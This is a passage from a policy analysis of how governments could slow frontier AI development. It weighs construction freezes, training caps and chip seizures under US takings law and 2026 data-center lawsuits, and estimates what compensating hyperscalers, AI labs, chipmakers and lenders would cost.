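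The deposits Harstad proposes buying are also cheap, because their owners would barely profit from extracting them. Buying the cheapest deposits works for coal because a tonne does the same damage whichever mine it comes from. But the chips that matter most for frontier training are among the most valuable, so a government that bought the cheapest chips would end up with old ones that nobody was going to use for a frontier model.

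### Work that moves abroad and knowledge that stays

Developers could also move their training to another country. The construction freeze would address this by banning exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work. Hardly any country would qualify if "comparable" included the bill's conditions on worker benefits and union jobs. But the ban wouldn't stop a country from using chips it had designed and made itself. The bill's findings show that this worries the industry, citing Demis Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too.

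Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which is called distillation, and may steal algorithms or the models themselves. If American models improved more slowly, these companies would have less to copy. Closing a German coal plant, by contrast, doesn't make a Polish one less productive. The argument is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it gets weaker as they catch up and depend less on American work. A long American pause would give them time to catch up.

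Buying hardware doesn't stop researchers from working, either. They could take jobs abroad, or stay and look for ways to train the same model with less computation. If their methods halved the computation needed each year, removing three-quarters of all AI chips would gain a government only two years before developers could train the same models on the rest. The superintelligence bill partly allows for this by having the head of the new department adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. A buyout contract could similarly tie the restriction to what a model can do, so that an owner couldn't take the money and reach the same result with fewer chips.

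## Would the law require payment to AI owners?

If the US government took AI chips from their owners, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. It probably wouldn't have to pay for a cap on frontier training, and a construction freeze falls somewhere in between. These answers are inferences from cases about land, crops and breweries, because web searches found no court ruling or academic article that applies takings law to a national limit on AI.

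The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Since 1922 the Supreme Court has held that the government must also pay when a regulation burdens property too heavily. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking.

| Restriction | Would the government have to pay? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze | Usually not, but perhaps for half-built sites | How long a freeze can last |
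| Cap on frontier training | Probably not | Whether it can force developers to reveal secrets |
| Seizure of chips | Yes | What the chips are worth |
| Order to switch chips off | Probably not if it is brief | How courts treat the chips' fall in value |
| Order to destroy chips | Unclear | Whether destruction counts as seizure |

### Seizing or destroying chips

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned federal rules that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins because the Takings Clause protects movable property from seizure just as it protects land. Chips are movable property too. But the Court added that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without being a seizure. A government that wants to avoid paying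 would therefore restrict how chips are used and leave them with their owners.

A temporary seizure also requires payment. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent. A cloud company could make the same argument if the government took over its data centers for a year.

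An order to destroy chips is harder to classify, because the owner loses the chips but the government doesn't get them. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim against Maryland's ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, partly because owners didn't have to hand them to the state. A ban on large AI clusters might survive for the same reason. Other judges might see an order to shred $1 billion of chips as equivalent to a seizure.

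### Restrictions that reduce value

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) gives landowners their strongest claim against a regulation. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban made them worthless. The Supreme Court held that a state must pay for such a total loss unless older property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

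Few AI owners would meet that standard. Under a construction freeze, the land could still hold a warehouse or a farm. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the court found no total loss where an owner who claimed to have lost $3.15 million kept land worth $200,000, about 6% of that sum. Under a training cap, chips could still run finished models. An order to scrap chips could wipe out their value entirely, but the court warned in *Lucas* that owners of movable property should expect that new rules may make it worthless.

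For anything short of a total loss, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had blocked an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges consider how much the rule costs the owner, how much it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. The terminal's owner lost, as most owners do under this test. The court cited earlier cases in which owners received nothing after their property lost 75% and 87.5% of its value.

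A training cap looks unlikely to require payment under that standard. In the previous section's example, restricting a cluster worth 100 to inference for a year cost its owner 10. Developers would lose more, but mostly in profits from models they haven't built. The Supreme Court called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which upheld a ban on selling eagle-feather artifacts that people already owned.

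Owners of half-built data centers have a better case because they have already spent money on a project that was legal when they started. According to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), courts in some states have held that owning land and a building permit isn't enough for a takings claim, but that a claim becomes viable once physical work begins. Much would also depend on which property the court measures the loss against. Losing a $500 million unfinished wing is a total loss if the court treats the wing as separate property, but a 10% loss if it considers the whole $5 billion campus.

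### How long a pause can last

A temporary ban on building can deprive an owner of all use of the land while it lasts. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that this alone entitled them to payment for a 32-month building freeze. The Supreme Court disagreed and said judges should weigh such freezes under the *Penn Central* test, though a freeze of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. The Legal 500 likewise concludes that courts generally treat about 12 months as reasonable, but the proposed federal freeze has no end date.

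A closer precedent for a pause in AI development is a wartime case. In 1942 the federal government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more urgent jobs. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. The judges relied partly on the demands of war, so the government might have a weaker case if it paused AI to prevent a disaster that many people doubt will happen.

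The Tahoe rule may be harder to apply to chips, because the court reasoned that land regains its value when a ban ends. If computing prices fall by 30% a year, chips would lose about 61% of their value in 32 months. An owner could argue that a pause of that length permanently destroys most of the chips' value. The government could reply that the chips would have lost that value anyway. No court seems to have considered the owner's argument for hardware that ages so quickly.

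Cities that delay projects indefinitely can be sued. In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, the city had kept a development hold on an empty lot since mid-2022. In August 2026 the appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Hermandorfer, reversed a lower court and ruled that the owner's takings claim was ready to be heard, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The case doesn't involve a data center, and the ruling doesn't mean that the city owes anything.

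### Trade secrets

A slowdown that forces companies to share their methods raises a separate problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency could use or disclose some of it. The law promised confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, under a law that warned companies about disclosure.

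Congress could probably require developers to publish future safety research as a condition of training new models, as in one option from Lifland and colleagues. Forcing a developer to publish secrets it already holds would be legally riskier. Even conditions have limits. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that Massachusetts couldn't make tobacco companies reveal their ingredients as a condition of selling cigarettes there. Giving auditors confidential access would be much safer, because the secrets would keep their value.

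Freezing construction or removing chips wouldn't normally reveal any secrets. The government might have to pay if it seized machines and used the models stored on them, since the models could be worth far more than the hardware.

### Bans on harmful businesses

The best precedents for a government that doesn't want to pay come from alcohol bans. Peter Mugler's Kansas brewery was worth $10,000, but after the state banned brewing, the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way it considered harmful.

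National Prohibition produced similar rulings. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), the court upheld a wartime ban on selling whiskey, noting that owners had been free to sell their stock for more than seven months. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), a brewer had no such period to sell its beer, and the court still required no payment.

A cap on training dangerous models fits these cases well, particularly since chips have more alternative uses than a brewery. Removing all advanced chips fits less well because it would also end harmless work. The Senate bill would keep its construction freeze in place partly to obtain a share of AI's gains for workers, and an owner could argue that this purpose has little to do with preventing harm.

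The alcohol cases are old, and *Lucas* narrowed them. A legislature can no longer avoid paying for a total loss of land value just by declaring the owner's plans harmful. Judges also might not accept a forecast of catastrophe from AI as readily as they accepted the dangers of drink. They usually defer to Congress on such questions, but AI companies would bring experts to dispute the danger.

### The disputes over data centers in 2026

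So far, the US lawsuits have concerned local land use rather than the speed of AI development. On May 12, 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted three to two for a one-year ban on starting data center construction. The developer RCM Hill sued two weeks later. It had contracted to pay over $80 million for more than 800 acres, where it planned a 1,235 MW project.

RCM Hill's *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026) argues that the ban destroyed all of the project's value. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county mostly appraised at $7,100 an acre. The difference on 800 acres is roughly $74 million. But RCM Hill had spent less than $1 million and hadn't yet bought the land, so if it could let the contracts lapse, most of its loss was profit it had hoped to make. The land would also have kept about 7% of its contract price, slightly more than the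 share that ruled out a total loss in *Palazzolo*.

The company could still have suffered serious financial harm. It needed to confirm by July 10 that it had every local approval, or risk losing its place in a one-time process for connecting large users to the Texas grid. It said losing its place would delay power to the site by about two years.

The argument that the county lacked authority was much stronger. Texas cities can zone land, but The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that counties typically can't block development. According to the complaint, the county's attorney told the commissioners before the vote that he didn't believe they had the legal authority. Congress would not have this problem because it has broad power over interstate business.

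The commissioners unanimously repealed the ban on June 4, saying they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability (KERA News, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). RCM Hill dropped the suit in July. KXXV reported that the county paid $100,000 towards the developer's legal fees, in a case it valued at $100 million. No judge decided whether the ban was a taking. The repeal might not have ended the takings claim, because *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) requires payment for the time a regulation was in force if it was a taking.

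Nashville has had more success in court. The developer DC BLOX had spent about $23 million on land beside the city's zoo when the city stopped processing permits for data centers. In October a federal judge dismissed all nine claims in the company's lawsuit, three without prejudice, and gave it 21 days to revise those three. The company hadn't made clear which property right it was defending, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*. The constitutional claims described in press reports concern due process and equal treatment rather than takings, so the ruling is weak evidence about whether the law requires compensation.

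Nashville is also considering a purchase. In August the city council voted 27 to 5 to let the city buy DC BLOX's site or take it through eminent domain, the power to force a sale (Bavto, 2026, *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*). A forced sale would require payment at market value. In December the zoning board ruled that DC BLOX had no right to build under the older, looser rules (NewsChannel 5, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). If that ruling stands, the site may be worth less, and the city may have to pay less in a forced sale.

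Other cases have depended on timing and money already spent. A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from a one-year county ban after the developer had spent $11 million (Beck (2026), *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). A Michigan city is arguing that a one-year pause isn't a final decision that a court can review (Goldberg (2026), *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*). In Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026), Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School says such suits are fairly cheap for developers but costly for local governments to defend.

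### Why Arizona may owe money that the Constitution doesn't require

The Constitution sets a minimum, and a state can choose to protect owners further. Arizona voters did so in 2006 with Proposition 207, which requires a state or local government to compensate owners if its new land-use law lowers the value of their property. Owners don't have to show the near-total loss that *Lucas* requires or pass the *Penn Central* test. The main exception covers rules that protect public health and safety.

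Phoenix began requiring special permits for data centers in 2025. Eleven landowners then filed claims totaling nearly $753 million, the largest for $155.4 million, according to AZBEX (2026). The Arizona Daily Star puts the original request at $750 million, about 10% of the city's operating budget. By mid-November, Phoenix had given four claimants waivers that let them build. One case was in court, and the rest were unsettled.

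In the court case, West Buckeye Road LP, which bought industrial land in 2021, wants more than $54 million from Phoenix. The company estimates that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million. The rest presumably reflects delay and the risk that the city refuses a permit, which are much harder to measure. KJZZ's *Court* reported that a judge had rejected the company's claim under the city's own ordinance but let the Proposition 207 claim proceed. To defeat that claim, Phoenix would have to prove at a hearing on November 17 that its rules were necessary to protect public health. Web searches found no report of the outcome, and on November 18 the Arizona Daily Star still described the case as pending.

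A landowner sued the town of Marana for $350 million over 93 acres, or about $3.8 million an acre, compared with about $770,000 an acre in the West Buckeye case. Both figures come from the owners. The town proposed to waive its rezoning requirement if the owner dropped the suit, paid $4 million for infrastructure and gave land to a veterans' cemetery. The Arizona Daily Star's *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* reported in December that the council split three to three and postponed its decision.

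Arizona's Proposition 207 gives owners a right to compensation, but so far it has mostly led to exemptions rather than buyouts. A city that can't afford to pay lets the owner build, so the restriction no longer applies where it would have had the most effect. A state that wanted to slow AI would need to set money aside first or persuade the courts that its rules protect health and safety. Arizona's legislature can't easily repeal Proposition 207, because the state constitution allows changes to voter-approved laws only by a three-quarters vote and only to further their purpose.

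The law could complicate the statewide freeze that some Arizona Democrats are considering. It wouldn't require payment for a federal slowdown, because a state statute can't bind Congress. It also covers only land, so owners couldn't use it to claim payment for chips or AI models.

### Foreign investors

Foreign owners may have another route to compensation. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) advises foreign investors in US data centers to check whether an investment treaty covers them, because a treaty may protect them better than domestic law. The law firm also suggests arranging their ownership to qualify for treaty protection before a dispute becomes foreseeable, though the time to do this for AI restrictions may already be running out.

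Only some foreign investors could bring treaty claims against the United States. US trade agreements with South Korea, Singapore and Chile allow investors to bring arbitration claims. The 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada gives most Mexican investors a narrower right, limited mainly to direct seizure and discrimination, and gives Canadian investors none. Japan and the United Arab Emirates, home to the large AI investors SoftBank and MGX, have no treaty with the United States that allows such claims. Investors also couldn't use the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall used against Germany, because the United States never joined it.

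The agreements also leave governments room to protect the public. Under the Korean agreement, non-discriminatory rules for public health or safety are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". If the United States says a measure protects its essential security, the tribunal must accept that the security exception applies. A training cap that Congress justified by the danger of cyberattacks would therefore be very hard to challenge. A local construction ban aimed at noise or water use would be easier to challenge, as would any rule that favored American owners.

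Other governments would have to check their own treaties. Chile, for example, could face claims from American cloud companies if it restricted their data centers. A country with strong treaty obligations might pay foreign owners but not domestic ones.

### When payment is voluntary

Congress could usually cap AI training immediately, even if courts later decided that the government owed the owners compensation. Owners can sue for that money in the Court of Federal Claims, and as long as they can, courts generally won't block the restriction.

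If the law requires a government to pay for a seizure, the owner is entitled to market value without promising anything in return. If the law requires no payment, a buyout is a political choice, and the government can offer less than the full loss, exclude companies that broke safety rules, or forbid recipients to spend the money on data centers abroad. An owner can refuse these terms but is still bound by the restriction.

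Many cases would fall between these two. Suppose an owner stands to lose 80 and has a one-in-four chance of winning full compensation in court. Ignoring legal costs and delay, the claim is worth 20. The government could reasonably pay about that much for a promise not to sue, even if it believed it owed nothing. Anything beyond 20 would be payment for political support, and voters could judge it as such.

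The government should be careful about what it promises AI owners in return for a slowdown. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors. Congress later changed the rules, and the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. A contract that promised an AI company a training allowance could create the same kind of liability, as Germany's 2002 nuclear allowances did. In a voluntary buyout, the government can avoid this liability by reserving the right to impose stricter limits later without further payment.

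## What would it cost to compensate the owners of AI compute and facilities?

Repaying the four largest hyperscalers for what they bought in 2025 and 2026 and haven't yet written off would cost about $1.0 trillion. Most slowdowns would leave owners some use of these assets and so justify a smaller payment, perhaps $100 billion for a freeze on construction or $240 billion for a year in which every chip is idle. These are rough calculations from published spending figures and stated assumptions, not estimates by a government or research institute.

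### What the largest owners have left to recover

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. A German stock-market article, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, puts their latest plans at about $730 billion. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article from the same website, the four companies spent about $200 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

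Suppose that 60% of the money bought equipment that lasts five years, 40% bought buildings and power connections that last 20, and the companies bought everything in the middle of each year and write it off evenly. By the end of 2026, the equipment from 2025 is a year and a half old, so 70% of its cost is left, or $172 billion out of $246 billion. The equipment from 2026 has 90% left, or $394 billion out of $438 billion. The buildings and power connections from both years add $436 billion, which brings the undepreciated balance to just over $1.0 trillion.

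The table shows what happens if the chips and other equipment last for more or less than five years.

| Equipment life | Equipment balance ($ billion) | Balance with buildings ($ billion) | Yearly equipment depreciation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 488 | 924 | 228 |
| 4 years | 537 | 973 | 171 |
| 5 years | 566 | 1,003 | 137 |
| 6 years | 586 | 1,022 | 114 |

The total balance hardly changes, because the companies made almost two-thirds of these purchases in the past year. The split between equipment and buildings has little effect either. If equipment accounted for 50% or 70% of the spending instead of 60%, the balance would change by less than 2%. Yearly depreciation, however, is twice as high with a three-year life as with a six-year life, which affects the price of a temporary pause.

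Resale prices would be the best guide to how long chips last. Astral Codex Ten says the price of computing power falls 30% a year. If equipment loses value at the same rate, it would be worth about $511 billion at the end of 2026, which is between the results for three and four years. But a particular chip may lose value faster or slower than computing power in general. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic has five-year leases for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, so the companies financing them presumably expect the chips to be useful for about that long.

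One depreciation schedule may not suit every chip. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to a new customer because fewer companies can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

The $1.0 trillion is too high for a US buyout for two reasons. The companies' spending totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as ordinary cloud servers and Amazon's warehouses. If a quarter of the spending went to these, the balance would fall to about $750 billion. The totals also include data centers in other countries, which a US slowdown might not restrict.

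But the figure also omits a lot of spending. Every $100 billion that the four companies spent in 2024 would add about $65 billion to the balance. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* also lists planned investment by other owners, including $92.5 billion by Oracle, $85.6 billion by SpaceX, $38 billion by CoreWeave and $27 billion by Nebius, another neocloud. On the same assumptions, these four other owners would add about $226 billion, though SpaceX's figure presumably includes rockets and Oracle's covers a financial year that ends in May 2027. Even with these additions, the figure may be too low, because Nvidia made 44% of its data-center sales in its latest quarter to customers other than the hyperscalers.

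The balance is also growing quickly. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the four companies spent that much, their balance would reach about $1.9 trillion by the end of that year. The estimate may cover more than these four companies, but waiting a year could still make compensation much more expensive for a government.

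### A price for each kind of slowdown

Under a construction freeze, owners would lose money they have spent on unfinished sites. On the assumptions above, the four companies spent $292 billion on buildings in 2026. They don't publish how much of that went into sites still unfinished. If half of it did, and the owners could recover 30% by selling or reusing the land and power connections, they would lose about $102 billion. Chips already delivered for these sites would still be usable elsewhere. Nvidia and the builders would lose profits on future sales rather than money already spent.

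The freeze would also make finished data centers scarcer. If the four companies' other assets rose in value by about 12%, the gain would cancel the group's overall loss, but it wouldn't help a company that owns only half-built sites.

Compensation for a cap on frontier training is harder to estimate. In the earlier example, chips worth 100 earned 40 a year after running costs, or 30 if the owner could use them only for inference. In the same proportions, the $566 billion of equipment would earn about $227 billion a year, and the cap would reduce that by about $57 billion.

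The real loss could be much higher or close to zero. Anthropic used at least 66% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 for training, research and running its own models internally, according to Tom's Hardware. If every chip owner had a similar mix and moved all of that computing to outside customers, the supply of inference would almost triple and rents could fall steeply. If earnings fell by half, owners would lose $113 billion a year. But Anthropic said customer demand had consistently exceeded what it could serve. If the same is true of other developers, customers might take up much of the extra supply.

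Idling every chip would cost owners their revenue minus the electricity and other running costs they avoid. Part of that money would have covered depreciation, and the rest would have been operating profit. Equipment depreciation is about $137 billion a year. The buildings would stand idle too, so if owners expect a 10% return on the whole balance, the lost profit is another $100 billion. The first year would cost about $237 billion in total. The rental example gives a similar figure, $227 billion, although it leaves out the buildings.

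Later years should cost less because the chips are aging. The government would still pay $221 billion in the second year under a formula based on straight-line depreciation. If rents fell by 30%, the chips would have earned only about $159 billion, so the government would overpay by about $60 billion.

Removing the chips for good would cost $566 billion at book value, and the owners would keep the buildings. If the buildings lost half their value because nobody else wanted sites designed for AI chips, the owners' total loss would be $785 billion.

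| Slowdown | Central price | Range when one assumption changes |
|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze | $102 billion once | $51 billion to $153 billion |
| Training cap | $57 billion a year | $0 to $113 billion |
| Idling all chips | $237 billion in the first year | $216 billion to $320 billion |
| Removing all chips | $566 billion once | $488 billion to $785 billion |

The range for the freeze comes from assuming that a quarter or three-quarters of the year's construction spending went into unfinished sites. The range for idling comes from assuming that equipment lasts six or three years. These prices cover only the physical assets of the four hyperscalers. They exclude the developers, whose losses would be mostly forgone profits.

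### Why company valuations give a much larger figure

Buying out OpenAI and Anthropic at their latest valuations would cost about $2.45 trillion, more than replacing everything in the table. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in a funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic had a market value of about $1.2 trillion on November 20, 2026, the day after it began trading on the stock market, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

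That price changes quickly. Anthropic's shares were at $87.28 on November 20, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) gives a price of $112.71 on December 2. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's market value rose by about $350 billion in those twelve days. The government would also have to decide whether to count shares that employees, noteholders and others could still claim. With those shares included, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on November 20.

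Investors pay so much because they expect the companies to grow. The Korea Times put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the past year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, and that it kept about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That would leave about $30 billion a year before salaries, research and other costs. An investor who paid ten times that amount would value the existing business at about $300 billion, a quarter of Anthropic's market value on November 20. Ten is only an illustration, but no plausible multiple comes close to the full market value unless the company is expected to grow a lot.

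Some of that growth could continue under a training cap, because more people could use the existing models, but much of it depends on models the cap would prevent. If the government paid the full market price, it would be compensating shareholders for expected profits from systems it had decided were too dangerous to build. Courts have been reluctant to treat lost future profits as a taking, so the government probably wouldn't owe shareholders for those profits.

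The share price also already reflects the chance of a slowdown. Amodei had called for one two months before the listing, so people who bought Anthropic shares in November had been warned that one was possible. If investors expected a buyout at market value, they would bid up the shares and raise the cost of the buyout. A government that wanted to base compensation on company values would therefore need to use their values from a date before it announced its plan.

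### Where the losses would fall

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so a slowdown could leave it paying for capacity it isn't allowed to use. It expected to spend at least $518 billion with six suppliers over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the company's confidential prospectus.

| Supplier | $ billion | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
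|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Mostly not |
| Google | 111.1 | No, it must pay even if it uses less |
| Amazon | 110 | No, it must pay even if it uses less |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | Over 20 | Not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. Anthropic would make these payments over many years, so they are worth less in today's money. If it paid $414 billion in equal amounts over nine years, the present value at a 10% discount rate would be about $265 billion.

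Other published totals are larger. UA.News, relaying a Fortune report, says Anthropic later disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion and warns that the estimate combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. A government shouldn't base a payment on any of these totals, because each includes the price of computing power that Anthropic could still use under a milder slowdown.

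These contracts could make a training cap a serious financial problem for Anthropic. Its existing business would earn about $30 billion a year before salaries and other costs, and it could save money on training. But Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, and it raised $93.5 billion from its share sale. If revenue stayed flat, that money would cover the gap for only about three years.

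As long as Anthropic can pay, its suppliers lose little. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" clause in the Amazon contract that requires Anthropic to make up the difference if it spends less than it promised. The only exception Mint mentions is a serious breach by Amazon. Anthropic might still argue that a law against using the chips excused it from paying, and a court would then have to decide which company bears the loss.

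If Anthropic stopped paying, some of the loss would pass to chipmakers. In October a group of lenders including Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. UA.News reports that if Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount still owed. If $40 billion were owed and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and they would lose the other $11 billion. If the equipment sold for nothing because the government had ordered the chips off the market, Broadcom would pay $29 billion and the lenders would still lose $11 billion.

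Nvidia made similar promises in August, when it agreed to guarantee the value of nine data-center buildings that the developer SB Energy is planning for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that the guarantee is limited to $105 billion and doesn't cover OpenAI's rent. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, a reading of the companies' regulatory filings, adds that each guarantee takes effect only once its building is complete and ready for service. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its financial year that starts in January 2028.

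The form of the slowdown would therefore determine who bears the loss in Ohio. Under a construction freeze, SB Energy and its lenders would bear it, because Nvidia's guarantees would never take effect. If the government instead idled the chips after the buildings opened, and OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia might have to pay. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a larger figure for Nvidia's exposure, but it may overlap with the Ohio guarantees, so adding the two could result in double-counting.

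Neoclouds have fewer resources to absorb a loss. Nscale, a British neocloud, lost $1 billion on revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. Its contract to provide Anthropic with a 460 MW site in West Virginia is worth $45 billion, over 40% of its total orders. But Nscale hadn't raised the money for the first building, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale doesn't secure the financing by a deadline. A payment based on the $45 billion contract would compensate Nscale for income it might never have received.

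Lenders to the largest hyperscalers are much safer, because these companies can repay them from advertising, software and retail sales. Moody's estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave had about $460 billion in direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Oracle was the weakest of the established companies, with an S&P credit rating one notch above junk.

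### How the government could pay for one loss twice

Even if all these companies had genuine losses, their claims to the government could add up to far more than the slowdown had cost. Suppose a tenant rents a data center for 50 a year and makes 65 from its customers before rent, for a profit of 15. Ignoring the landlord's running costs, an order to idle the site for a year destroys 65 of income. The table shows how different contracts divide that loss.

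| What happens to the rent | Tenant loses | Landlord loses | Guarantor loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant keeps paying | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| The tenant stops paying | 15 | 50 | 0 | 65 |
| The tenant stops paying and a guarantor covers 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 65 |

If the tenant claims 65 because its lease requires it to keep paying, and the landlord claims 50 because it fears a default, the government could pay 115 for a loss of 65. The lender might then make a third claim for the loan on the same building. Adding up companies' published totals could lead to the same double counting, because Amazon's reported order backlog of $578 billion presumably includes the $110 billion that Anthropic promised it.

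The government could avoid paying twice for the same loss by calculating a single loss for each site and asking everyone with a claim on it to agree on how to divide the money. It would pay nobody until they had all given up further claims. This would be slower than paying the registered owner, but the owner may not hold all the claims. Perera found that SB Energy could sell a building in Ohio, along with its lease, and keep the right to future guarantee payments from Nvidia. If the government paid only the new owner, SB Energy could still seek compensation.

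Payments can also overlap when a compute owner holds shares in an AI company that rents from it. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint, and could hold up to 12% of the company. If the government bought out Anthropic's shareholders at market value and also paid Amazon for lost rent from Anthropic, Amazon would receive both payments. These can cover separate losses, one in rent and one in the value of its shares. But Anthropic's share price already reflects the rent it owes. If a buyout cancels that rent, Anthropic becomes more valuable, and the government should deduct the saving from what it pays the shareholders.

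### What share prices reveal about the losses

Investors' reactions to the prospect of a slowdown are a poor guide to what owners would lose. AI and chip stocks fell worldwide after Amodei's essay in September. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) says chip stocks recovered within about a week, as Meta's new AI assistant became popular. Investors may have decided that the slowdown wouldn't happen, or that it would hurt less than they had feared.

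The reaction to the Democrats' win in the November 3 midterms was larger. Voters backed some restriction on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026). Shares rose the day after the election. A day later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $2 trillion in value as investors worried about a crackdown on AI, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). It recovered a small part of this loss that Friday.

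That fall was about 20 times the estimated cost of a construction freeze. The two figures measure different things, because shares reflect profits that investors expect over decades, and many companies in the index own no data centers. But the fall casts some doubt on the idea that scarcity would make up for the owners' losses. If investors had expected higher rents from finished sites to outweigh everything else, the hyperscalers' shares should have held up. The hyperscalers and three other large technology companies lost about $1 trillion between them.

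The market was also weak before the vote. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, reports that chip stocks worldwide had already fallen 20%, which analysts blamed on borrowing costs, depreciation, negative cash flow and uncertain returns. In October, Alphabet had lost about $500 billion in market value in a day after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled.

Nvidia's price swings later in November had even less to do with a slowdown. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* recounts that the company gained nearly $1 trillion in value on November 23, when its board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive eleven days after he stepped down. His return raised Nvidia's value by about as much as the four hyperscalers' entire undepreciated balance. The shares then fell sharply over the next two days amid worries about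 tariffs and interest rates.

### When weak demand makes a buyout look like a bailout

The fair price of a chip depends on what it would have earned without the slowdown. Suppose a cluster worth 100 rents for 50 a year and costs 10 to run, so it earns 40. If demand weakens and the rent halves, earnings fall to 15, and so does the fair payment for a one-year pause. If the rent drops below 10, the owner would save money by switching the chips off, so the government shouldn't pay anything.

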